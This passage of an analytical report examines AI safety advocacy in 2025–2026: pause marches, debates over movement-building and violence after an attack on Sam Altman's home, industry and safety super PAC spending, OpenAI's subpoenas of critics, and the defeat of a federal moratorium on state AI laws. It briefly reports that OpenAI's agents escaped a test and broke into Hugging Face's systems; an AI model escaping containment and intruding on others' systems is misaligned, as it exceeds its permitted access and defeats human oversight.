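| February | London, from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta | About 300 at its peak | Public support for a pause from the heads of the leading AI companies |
| March | San Francisco, from Anthropic to OpenAI and xAI | Nearly 200 | A promise from each company to pause if the others do |
| 11 July | San Francisco, from OpenAI to Anthropic and Google DeepMind | About 400 | The same promise |
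| 18 September | San Francisco, outside OpenAI and Anthropic | "Small", according to a hostile blog | An emergency response to the AI race |
| 21 November | London, from near the BBC to Downing Street | Hundreds | A halt to frontier development, and tighter regulation |

The February estimate comes from Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Pull the Plug, which organised that march with PauseAI, put the day's total at 500, including people at the discussion afterwards. Financial Express (2026) reported the San Francisco turnouts, and Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) covered the march to Downing Street. These numbers are tiny for an issue that worries so many people, and a September headline in a German newspaper was about how few of them protest (Walsroder Zeitung, *PauseAI*, 2026).

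### How the companies responded

Stop the AI Race, Trazzi's group, asks only that each chief executive promise to pause on the condition that every other major laboratory in the world credibly pauses too. This condition is clever because it keeps a company from using its rivals as an excuse for refusing. But the promise would commit a company to very little, because some laboratory would probably refuse to pause.

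Even so, the companies had not replied directly by July, according to Financial Express. The group's website cites Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said "I think so" when a collective pause came up in an interview. But that interview was in January, before either San Francisco march.

Amodei's September proposal for a joint slowdown was close to what the marchers wanted. They may have had some influence on him, but a more obvious cause is that OpenAI's agents escaped a test in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* notes that incidents like this one had prompted warnings from people inside the industry.

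The same break-in led California to sue OpenAI in November, as ABC Color's *California demanda a OpenAI por supuestos riesgos al público durante sus pruebas* (2026) reported. Rob Bonta, the state's attorney general, said that accounts of the attack had evoked science-fiction fantasies about runaway AI, but he blamed a culture at OpenAI that put growth ahead of safety. Bonta could therefore sue a frontier company without accepting the argument on the marchers' placards.

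### What Leicht predicted

In September 2025, before any of these marches, Leicht advised AI safety advocates not to build a popular movement. He thought it would damage the experts who advise governments and the public support advocates already had.

His argument about the experts starts from how few people know much about AI safety, follow the arguments, or know who makes them. A lawmaker might first hear of "AI safety" from news of a protest, and then judge a think tank's researchers by what the protesters did. Opponents would seize on every blunder, and could easily show a connection if the same donors paid for the protesters and the researchers.

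Leicht acknowledged research in which moderates gain from a contrast with radicals, but he argued that this happens only when the public can tell the two groups apart. He considered that very unlikely if the safety field had created the protest movement. He pointed out that the field had already suffered from its association with Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist donor whose company collapsed in 2022.

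His argument about public support concerns astroturfing, which means presenting a funded and organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling. Politicians care about 5,000 protesters less for their votes than as a sign that many other voters feel the same way. If politicians learn that donors recruited the protesters, they can't infer much about other voters from the protest.

Leicht's example is from 2025, when 99 senators voted to drop a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. He thinks they did so because the opposition was plainly genuine, with Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn as its best-known voices. PauseAI had joined in, but it contributed far less than Bannon's campaign. If safety groups had spent the previous year organising right-wing populists, supporters of the proposal could have dismissed the calls to senators as manufactured. He adds that administration officials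 were already tracking safety donors and ignoring much of the advice from groups those donors funded.

He also expected a movement to keep making outdated demands, because thousands of people can't change their slogans each time the technology changes. A campaign to stop AI at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, would be unworkable now. The 2026 marchers have largely avoided this problem by asking for a pause without naming a technical limit.

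Leicht would rather see several narrow organisations, each speaking for an identifiable group. Encode does this for young people, and others could do it for artists worried about copyright or workers worried about their jobs. He wanted safety donors to stay well away from movement-building.

### The lockdown and the firebombing

Two months after that warning, Kirchner reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence during an argument with Matthew Hall, another of Stop AI's leaders, and allegedly assaulted him. Callers then told the police that Kirchner had threatened to go to OpenAI's San Francisco offices and "murder people", and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Kirchner disappeared and was still missing in April 2026, according to Goldman. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025 and remains committed to nonviolence.

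The second, far more serious test came early on 10 April 2026, when an attacker threw a firebomb at Altman's home in San Francisco. It set fire to an outside gate, and nobody was hurt. Soon afterwards police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters, where he had allegedly threatened to burn down the building and kill the people inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) describes court documents alleging that he was carrying a text that threatened Altman and discussed humanity's "impending extinction".

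In May he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson. The state charges carry 19 years to life, and he also faces federal charges, according to WTOP News' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best" in Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge at his bail hearing accepted that he might be seriously ill but kept him in custody to protect the public, Courthouse News reported.

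At a hearing in July, the court learned that he had a diagnosis that could make him eligible for diversion, which generally means treatment instead of prosecution. The defence was not seeking diversion at that stage. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

His known links to the protest groups are slight, though most of the details come from the groups themselves. PauseAI says he joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack. He posted 34 messages and had no role in the organisation. None of the messages explicitly called for violence, but in December 2025 he wrote that it was "time to actually act", and a moderator warned him. He also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. When told it would, he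 stopped posting.

PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute all condemned the attack. But Sriram Krishnan, an AI adviser at the White House, wrote, "The doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite," as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. San Francisco's district attorney asked the country to reflect on the "incendiary rhetoric" in debates about AI. Altman himself called fear of AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

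### Separating the accusation from the damage

Krishnan's "doomers" could mean anyone from a Stop AI blockader to a salaried think tank researcher. Leicht had predicted this guilt by association, but it didn't depend on shared donors, because Krishnan blamed the warnings themselves. An expert group that also warns about extinction is exposed to the same charge, so Leicht's advice to donors would have given it little protection.

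Krishnan's post is also poor evidence of damage, because he spoke for a camp that already opposed these advocates. David Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering six months earlier. Better evidence would be a sympathetic senator who stopped taking advocates' calls, a donor who withdrew, or a fall in public support for regulation. Measuring that fall would require a poll that was already under way when the firebombing happened, because nobody could plan a survey around it as Social Change Lab did around the M25 protests.

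Protest groups suffered the clearest losses. Goldman writes that Stop AI's momentum "unraveled" after Kirchner disappeared. Valerie Sizemore, one of the group's leaders, said after the firebombing that some members were anxious about becoming associated with it. The attack also overshadowed PauseAI US's work in Washington. Elmore was travelling there for a peaceful demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when it happened, and she had to answer questions about the suspect when she landed.

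The evidence on the wider cause is only indirect, but it doesn't suggest a collapse in support. The San Francisco march in July was twice the size of the one in March. Fear of job losses may account for some of that growth, since technology companies had already laid off more than 120,000 people in 2026. A month after the attack, more than a hundred British parliamentarians still supported ControlAI's campaign. In November, most voters in NBC's exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily in their vote.

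This doesn't rule out a smaller or temporary loss of support. The Hugging Face break-in, which came between the attack and the election, could have won back people the attack had put off. Support for regulation may also hold up better than support for the people who talk about extinction. Most Americans are pessimistic about AI, but The Philadelphia Inquirer notes that they generally worry about more immediate problems, such as automation at work. People who want AI rules because they fear for their jobs have little reason to change their minds over a firebomb in San Francisco.

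The movement has also been accused of astroturfing. After the September protest, *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (Eastman, 2026), an article on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, put the word "protests" in quotation marks. The article doesn't show that any legislator agreed, and legislators can also consult polls, which are much harder to stage than a march.

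Organised letter-writing may be more vulnerable to this charge than marches are. A legislator's assistant who opens a hundred similar messages from ControlAI's supporters could reasonably wonder how many of the senders would have written unprompted. Leicht described this doubt, and it would remain even if every sender were sincere.

### Does talk of extinction lead to violence?

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher who writes the newsletter *AI Panic*, told Goldman that apocalyptic rhetoric can radicalise young, anxious people who are looking for a purpose, even when nobody calls for violence. She singled out Eliezer Yudkowsky for insisting that extinction is imminent, and cited the lockdown at OpenAI as a warning sign. Her argument has some force, because a person who believes that a few executives are about to kill everyone may conclude that almost anything is justified to stop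 them.

Some people in the field accept part of this. Agustín Covarrubias helps run Kairos, a non-profit that encourages people to work on risks from advanced AI. He doesn't think the safety community is to blame for the attack, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as justifying extreme action, and that preventing radicalisation has to be an "active, ongoing effort".

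Others pointed out in reply to Krishnan that AI executives, including Altman, issue similar warnings. This makes Krishnan look selective, but it does not refute Weiss-Blatt, because a frightening message could do harm no matter who delivers it.

The better answer is that organised politics gives frightened people an alternative to violence. PauseAI argues that without peaceful channels, more people with legitimate worries will act alone and without support, according to The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home was likely driven by AI extinction* (2026). Sizemore says much the same about Stop AI. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, draws a parallel with the Luddites, 19th-century English textile workers who, in his account, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about machinery. He thinks it would be wrong to blame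 violence on the mere existence of groups that want a pause.

The April attack doesn't settle the question. If the charges are true, the suspect had access to a peaceful group for two years and attacked anyway. But many people have heard that AI could cause extinction and hardly any have become violent, so the message can't cause violence by itself. It could still contribute, and a rare reaction matters more as the audience grows. The defence's claim of psychosis makes it even harder to know what the warnings contributed.

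People have also made threats over AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. Days before the attack on Altman's home, someone fired shots into the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a data centre. Gibson said he found a note reading "No data centers", though the police had not named a suspect or a motive. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton, counted at least six cases in a year of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or data centres. Residents who oppose data centres mostly complain about electricity bills and noise.

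Advocates who believe AI could kill everyone can't be expected to keep quiet about it, but they can choose how much to aim the warning at individuals. The Decoder quotes an essay published under the suspect's name that blamed "a few insecure men at the top" for a decision that was already final. A speaker who says that AI is dangerous and that a particular law would reduce the danger gives listeners something lawful to do. Trazzi took a worse approach in July 2026, three months after the firebombing, when he led marchers in chanting expletives about Altman and Amodei.

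### How groups keep discipline

The Center for AI Safety had good reason to part with John Sherman over his remark about burning down AI labs, because an organisation that advises lawmakers can hardly keep a spokesman whose words sound like a call for arson. It would have been better to find the clips of him saying it before hiring him.

Critics still used Sherman's earlier work after the parting. When Weiss-Blatt criticised PauseAI's rhetoric after the firebombing, she pointed to a 2024 documentary in which he interviews Elmore about the threat of extinction. She acknowledged that Elmore never advocates violence in the film.

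PauseAI tries to prevent such problems. It forbids illegal activity, vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. Moderators warn anyone whose post might hint at violence that calls for violence will lead to a ban. Stop AI allows civil disobedience but also bans talk of violence.

These rules protect the group better than they protect anyone else. When Elmore forced out Kirchner and Reichstadter, PauseAI no longer had to answer for them, but they founded a group with looser rules and a confusingly similar name. Stop AI's firm answer to the suspect kept violent posts off its forum, but it also meant that nobody there could see what he was thinking in the months before the attack. Covarrubias's call for active prevention suggests that moderators should do more when someone asks a question like the suspect's, perhaps by talking to him privately or finding someone qualified who can.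 If someone makes a specific threat, moderators need to tell the police, as the callers did about Kirchner.

Groups also need to keep their records. After the firebombing, PauseAI banned the suspect's account, and a moderator began deleting his messages, which was the usual procedure. The moderator stopped when they realised that investigators might need the messages. The messages were also PauseAI's best evidence that it had never encouraged him.

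## Do election spending and legal threats win AI policy fights?

Most of the pressure on American politicians over AI is lawful, and much of it comes from committees with tens of millions of dollars to spend on elections. In 2026 the industry's threats seem to have made some candidates wary of talking about regulation. But its most expensive attack, on the RAISE Act's sponsor Alex Bores, also brought the industry's opponents money and recruits.

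### How a threat reaches politicians whom nobody attacks

A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise unlimited sums from people, companies and unions, and spend them on advertisements for or against candidates. It can't give the money to a candidate or plan its spending with one. It must report its donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but donors can avoid publicity by giving to a nonprofit that passes the money on.

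The AI industry's backers copied their approach from Fairshake, a super PAC funded by cryptocurrency companies. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, using it to punish candidates who want rules the donors oppose, and giving money to friendly candidates in both parties.

The committee can deter many legislators by attacking a few. A legislator who sees a colleague lose after sponsoring an AI bill may decide not to sponsor one herself, without the committee spending anything on her race. Suppose the committee has $100 million and a serious attack costs $8 million, so it can afford about twelve. A lone sponsor would be the obvious target, but if 200 legislators sponsored the bill, each would face about a 6% chance of being attacked. The threat is therefore strongest against whoever goes first, and it weakens when many legislators act together.

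### Leading the Future

Leading the Future's main super PAC raises money and passes it to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. A linked nonprofit, Build American AI, doesn't have to name its donors. When it launched its first advertisements, Leading the Future (2025) said it supported candidates who would advance a "smart, clear, and consistent national regulatory framework", which in practice means federal preemption.

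The network has announced much larger sums than its main committee has reported. It said it had raised more than $125 million in 2025, according to Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins*. But the committee's filings show that it had received $75.5 million by the end of March 2026, including $25.2 million that year, which leaves about $50 million for 2025. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $12.5 million each from Greg and Anna Brockman, and $100,000 from the AI search company Perplexity. Pledges and gifts to the nonprofit may explain the difference. The announced figure is the one that makes a threat effective, since few candidates will check it against the filings.

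FEC (2026) records show the main committee still had $51.1 million at the end of March. By the end of June it had $31.5 million, after sending $20 million to its two affiliates, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

The network supported many candidates and attacked very few. According to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*, the network had bought advertisements, text messages or mailings in 36 House and Senate races. By July it had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats, according to figures from the tracking project Citation Needed. It had spent $8 million opposing Democrats, roughly what it spent on Bores alone, and nothing opposing Republicans.

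### Public First and its company money

According to Urwin's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*, former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in late 2025 to support candidates who want stronger AI rules. Its structure resembles its rival's, with a nonprofit, Public First Action, behind one super PAC for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both.

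Anthropic's $40 million was half of what Public First Action had raised by summer, according to Scripps News. Anthropic stipulated that its money could not go to elections, Sledge reports. The condition restrains the network less than it seems to, because a group can spend Anthropic's money on other work and leave more of its other donors' money for campaigns.

Five Anthropic staff also gave directly, supplying about $3.15 million of the $4.91 million that the bipartisan super PAC had raised by the end of September, according to Transformer. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of that. The Democratic super PAC, Jobs and Democracy PAC, had raised $20.7 million by then, about three-quarters of it directly from Public First Action, which doesn't have to disclose its donors. A voter who looks up the advertiser therefore finds another organisation's name, as often happens with Leading the Future.

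Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit. The two figures may not cover the same kinds of spending, but they make it hard to argue that the industry simply outspent its critics.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

In November 2025, Leading the Future named Bores, a New York State Assembly member running for an open congressional seat in Manhattan, as its first target. In *Silicon Valley Is Spending $10 Million Against My Campaign*, Bores writes that the group promised to spend "millions" and raised this to at least $10 million three weeks later. He also says its founders wanted to "make an example" of him.

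One advertisement attacked Bores over immigration. He had worked for Palantir, a data company that supplies the federal immigration agency ICE, and the narrator claimed ICE ran on his technology. WTOP News' *Cómo están influyendo Palantir y el dinero de la IA* (2026) points out that Joe Lonsdale, one of Leading the Future's founders, had also co-founded Palantir. Bores replied that he had left Palantir because of its ICE contract. The choice of subject suggests the strategists didn't expect Manhattan Democrats to reject Bores for regulating AI.

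Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026. Late that night, his Assembly colleague Micah Lasher had 40,106 votes (39%) to Bores's 35,822 (35%), according to *Upper West Sider Micah Lasher Wins NY-12 Congressional Race* (Saltonstall and Seltz, 2026). Jack Schlossberg came a distant third.

The attacks made Bores better known. In November, Weigel (2025) wrote in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* that Bores "wasn't even close to frontrunner status" when the committee targeted him, and that the attention had helped his campaign. By June he was widely seen as a front-runner, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*.

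WNYC's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* reports that the spending against Bores prompted groups linked to Anthropic to support him. Think Big spent $8.16 million opposing him, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Estimates of Public First's spending on his behalf range from $13 million to $15 million. City & State (2026) puts total spending on his side at about $18 million, including money from a super PAC funded by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen.

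Bores lost even though he had about twice as much outside money behind him as Leading the Future spent against him, so it is hard to attribute his defeat to the attack. Lasher had the support of Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, and Governor Kathy Hochul. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that he also had $10 million from a super PAC backed by former mayor Michael Bloomberg. The candidates' views on Israel were another major issue, according to *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (Jewish Insider, 2026). The attack may have helped Bores stand out in a crowded field and still have cost him the last four points.

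But a threat can deter other legislators even if it didn't cause the defeat. A legislator in another state probably won't study Lasher's endorsements, but will remember that the industry promised to punish the sponsor of an AI law and that the sponsor then lost.

Leading the Future also lost some of its own support because of the attack. After the race, Greg Brockman came under heavy pressure from OpenAI employees and withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, three times what the network had spent on attacking Bores. The investor Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Public First Action, meanwhile, raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, and its organisers credited a backlash against the industry's spending, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised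 $80 million* (2026).

### Why win rates mislead

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Bores primary | $8 million against him | $13 million to $15 million for him |
| Backed candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races still uncalled | 10 of 17 |

*Source for the midterm totals and results: NDTV Profit.*

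Leading the Future had a much higher win rate, but a committee can get a high win rate without influencing any election. If a committee backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance, an average of 42 of the 48 will win even if its advertising has no effect.

Many of the candidates Leading the Future backed held safe seats, and most of those in riskier races lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that two super PACs in or close to its network spent $4.8 million on Senator Darline Graham of South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that American Mission also spent over $500,000 on each of two Republican House candidates who lost, Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. An opposing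 ad criticised Buckhout for having an AI super PAC's support. But 2026 was a bad year for Republicans everywhere, so these defeats don't show that the money hurt the candidates.

The Democratic wave also distorts Public First's results. Several of its losing candidates were Republicans, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. A fairer test of either network would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the spending began.

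A candidate's victory also does not guarantee support for the donor's policy. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI regulation. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails on AI after he won.

Legislators wondering whether an AI law will end their careers can learn more from the results of candidates who wrote one. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who co-wrote Colorado's AI law, both won House seats with Public First's help. Their victories show that regulating AI needn't put voters off, but neither faced anything like the $8 million campaign against Bores, so they don't show that a sponsor can survive an attack of that size.

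### How much AI mattered to voters

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress or governor with advertisements on "tech accountability", compared with two such advertisements by Democrats and their allies from 2020 to 2024. The group has a stake in this finding because it campaigns against big technology companies and urges Democrats to do the same. But even a much smaller number would be a large change.

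The most common themes in those advertisements were the cost of living and political corruption. Some candidates warned of AI's dangers, and Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia mentioned human extinction in his victory speech. But winning an election by blaming data centres for electricity bills doesn't commit a candidate to supporting a law on frontier AI.

Sledge found that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general elections, and he concludes that they had realised how unpopular AI had become. Leading the Future said instead that money does more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. Public First also largely stayed out of these races, although it was on the popular side of the issue, which suggests that unpopularity wasn't the only reason.

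### The Guardrails Action letter

On 7 October, four weeks before the election, the groups that wanted regulation made their own threat in the Guardrails Action letter that Gold reported. In February, Public First Action had only asked candidates to say where they stood, according to Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* (2026).

On the day of the letter, the super PAC Guardrails Alliance announced that it would spend $1.2 million against three candidates: Flint, the Arizona Republican Jay Feely and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez. Leading the Future had backed all three (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Tech workers and unions had launched Guardrails Alliance in June with $5 million (Constantin, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance*). Later in October, another committee, Tomorrow Together, spent $2.5 million on advertisements against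 Republican senators Jon Husted of Ohio and Roger Marshall of Kansas (Gold, 2026, *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans*).

All five lost. The Democratic wave could explain the four Republican defeats, but not Gomez's, because he lost to another Democrat, the democratic socialist Angela Gonzales-Torres. Guardrails Alliance also spent $300,000 supporting her. His defeat is the best evidence that these groups can unseat someone, but it is one race, and her own campaign may have mattered more.

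The results are weaker evidence on whether the letter changed anyone's policy. A threat like this is meant to work by offering its targets a way out, here a commitment to safety rules. But Guardrails Alliance announced its three targets on the day of the letter, so they had no time to respond. It chose them for their industry backing, which they may not have asked for, since a super PAC doesn't need a candidate's permission to support him. A threat would give politicians more reason to change if it depended on something they control, such as a vote on a particular bill. The test will come in the new Congress, when members know that Guardrails Alliance and Leading the Future both plan to keep spending.

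### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also pressure critics through the courts. In August 2025, while the California legislature was considering SB 53, a sheriff's deputy brought a subpoena from OpenAI to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which was sponsoring the bill. Calvin made this public on 10 October and said OpenAI had demanded his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

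The subpoena came from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, was trying to stop the company from changing its nonprofit structure. Encode had filed a brief opposing the change. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had sided with Musk and whether they were working with him. He added that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Calvin said Musk did not fund Encode.

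Other nonprofits received subpoenas. Tyler Johnston, who runs a small watchdog called the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked for his group's communications with journalists, congressional offices and former employees about the restructuring. A company being sued can reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying its critics, but a list of funders would have mostly answered that question, and messages to legislators about a safety bill have little to do with it.

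The public reaction was bad for OpenAI, and some of the criticism came from inside the company. Joshua Achiam, who led its work on "mission alignment", wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great" and that he might be risking his career by saying so.

The subpoena did not stop the bill. Encode refused to hand over the documents and kept lobbying, and the legislature passed SB 53 in September. The backlash came too late to help the bill, which Newsom had signed eleven days before Calvin spoke out. If the subpoenas affected policy, they probably did so by using up small groups' time and money, or by discouraging people who never received one. Such effects are hard to measure because people rarely report that they decided to keep quiet.

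### Deterrence against countermobilisation

The best evidence that the industry's election threats worked is the advice given to candidates it never attacked. In September 2026 Politico reported that Democratic advisers were privately telling candidates in close races to avoid AI regulation, for fear of "a tidal wave of spending against them", as quoted in Common Dreams' *'F*ck the Consultants'*. The report doesn't show how many candidates followed this advice. Plenty of Democrats still criticised technology companies that autumn, but they could do so while avoiding AI regulation, since an advertisement about billionaires and electricity bills doesn't commit a candidate to a safety law. The industry also couldn't afford to punish every candidate who attacked it, because so many were doing so at once.

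Countermobilisation is easier to see than deterrence, because public records show donations and new committees but not the bills that nervous legislators never introduced. It therefore looks larger, though it may not be. Leading the Future clearly lost supporters over the Bores campaign, but whether it also became less able to get the policies it wants depends on what Congress does.

Senate rules favor whoever wants to block a law. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes, as Leading the Future's spokesman Jesse Hunt reminded his opponents after the election. AI safety advocates would have to win over 60 senators, while the industry could block a bill by keeping 41 from supporting it. Fear is better suited to blocking bills than to passing them, because a frightened senator can do nothing.

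Yet Leading the Future also wants a new law, federal preemption, which needs 60 votes too. Until it passes, states can keep regulating AI. If Congress were too nervous to act, the companies would avoid federal safety rules but still face the state laws they object to. This is one reason for proposals to preempt state laws in exchange for federal safety rules.

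## Can groups with different complaints about AI campaign together?

Groups that want very different things from AI policy have won one big fight together. On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from President Trump's budget bill. Republican governors, bereaved parents, unions, evangelical Christians, Steve Bannon and AI safety advocates had all opposed the moratorium. Their task was easier than that of many coalitions because they only had to block a measure.

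### How the moratorium fell

The moratorium would have kept states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, including laws they had already passed. It was the top priority of companies such as Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). The House passed the budget bill before most opponents of the moratorium had noticed it was included. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* reports that Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and later said she would have voted no if she had known about the moratorium.

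The Senate can pass a budget bill with a simple majority, but only if its clauses deal with taxes and spending. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main backer there, therefore made it a condition of federal grants. That gave opponents a new argument. They warned that a state with AI laws could lose its share of a $42 billion broadband fund, not just of the $500 million meant for AI, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025).

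Opposition grew through June. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* lists legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors among the opponents. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025) adds the Teamsters union, the civil rights group NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) quotes a letter from Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who is suing a chatbot company over her 14-year-old son's suicide, saying the moratorium would let companies sell dangerous products "with impunity". Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued against the moratorium in the New York Times, and the White House was reportedly annoyed with Anthropic for lobbying against its policies, according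 to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

The moratorium still nearly survived. On Sunday 29 June its loudest Republican critic, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt state laws that protected children or stopped AI from copying performers' voices. She agreed partly because she hoped Cruz would then advance her Kids Online Safety Act, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*. Later that night LawAI, a legal research group, published an analysis showing that the exemptions might not work, because a state law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

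Two campaigns reached Blackburn the next day. Advocacy groups passed the analysis to Senate leaders, and 130 organisations made the same objection in a letter. Meanwhile, The Verge's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* recounts that Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer and activist, rang Steve Bannon at 8am and asked for the first hour of his show. Davis urged viewers to call their senators and reject an "AI amnesty", and he and Bannon reportedly called Blackburn's office. Davis also says he texted Trump to advise him to stay neutral, according to Broadband Breakfast's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). That night Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to strike the whole clause.

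Accounts differ on why Blackburn changed her mind. IAPP's *A view from DC* credits the letter and Cruz's refusal to remove the disputed phrase, while Woolf emphasises the angry calls from Bannon and others. The two probably reinforced each other. The lawyers gave Blackburn a reason she could defend in public, and Bannon's audience made that reason risky to ignore. The governors had already made it respectable for Republicans to oppose something the White House wanted, and the parents had made child protection a requirement for any compromise.

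AI safety groups lobbied against the moratorium too, but the politicians who opposed it mostly gave other reasons. Blackburn talked about children and musicians, and the governors talked about states' powers. Greene came closest to the safety advocates' argument when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be capable of in ten years.

The coalition achieved less than the 99 votes suggest, because it had needed to move only a few senators. After Blackburn changed sides, a reporter quoted in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB* counted only three likely Republican votes against the moratorium. With every Democrat, that made 50 votes to strike it, one short of a majority. After more Republicans defected, the moratorium was going to fail, and even Cruz voted to remove it.

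Blackburn's part in the victory may have hurt her child-safety bills. IAPP reported that leaders of both commerce committees were frustrated with her and that the bills had become much less likely to advance.

### Why passing a law takes more agreement

The moratorium's opponents didn't have to agree on what the law should be. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator who campaigned against the moratorium, wanted Texas to keep regulating AI lightly. The Republican governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" in the same letter that opposed the moratorium. Cantwell wanted a new federal framework. Many safety advocates wanted binding rules for frontier developers. Removing the moratorium left all of them free to pursue their own plans.

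To pass a federal law together, these groups would have to agree on which companies it covered, who enforced it and whether states could go further. So far, they have mainly agreed on statements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 opposes AI systems that can resist shutdown or improve themselves without human control, but it doesn't commit its signatories to a particular bill. They include Bannon, the former Democratic official Susan Rice and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, according to Intelligibberish's *Steve Bannon and Susan Rice Agree* (2026).

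In May 2026 more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon, asked the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before companies could release them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Days later, Trump backed out of signing an executive order on AI that many in Washington had thought was settled. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) attributes his decision to tech billionaires. The populist right had helped stop a measure in 2025, but it couldn't get Trump to adopt one.

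A mixed coalition can show politicians that a bill has broad support, but its members have more differences to settle. Even when they settle them, the bill can fail, as the 2009 climate bill did. Still, unusual allies are probably worth more to AI safety advocates now than they were before 2023. Few voters were paying attention to AI then, and politicians had less reason to care how broad the support was.

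### The quarrel between safety and ethics advocates

AI ethics and AI safety advocates quarrelled publicly in 2023, although they might seem the most natural allies because both want to regulate the same companies. That spring, warnings about extinction reached a mass audience. The Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to speak about the dangers, and the heads of several leading AI companies signed a Center for AI Safety statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

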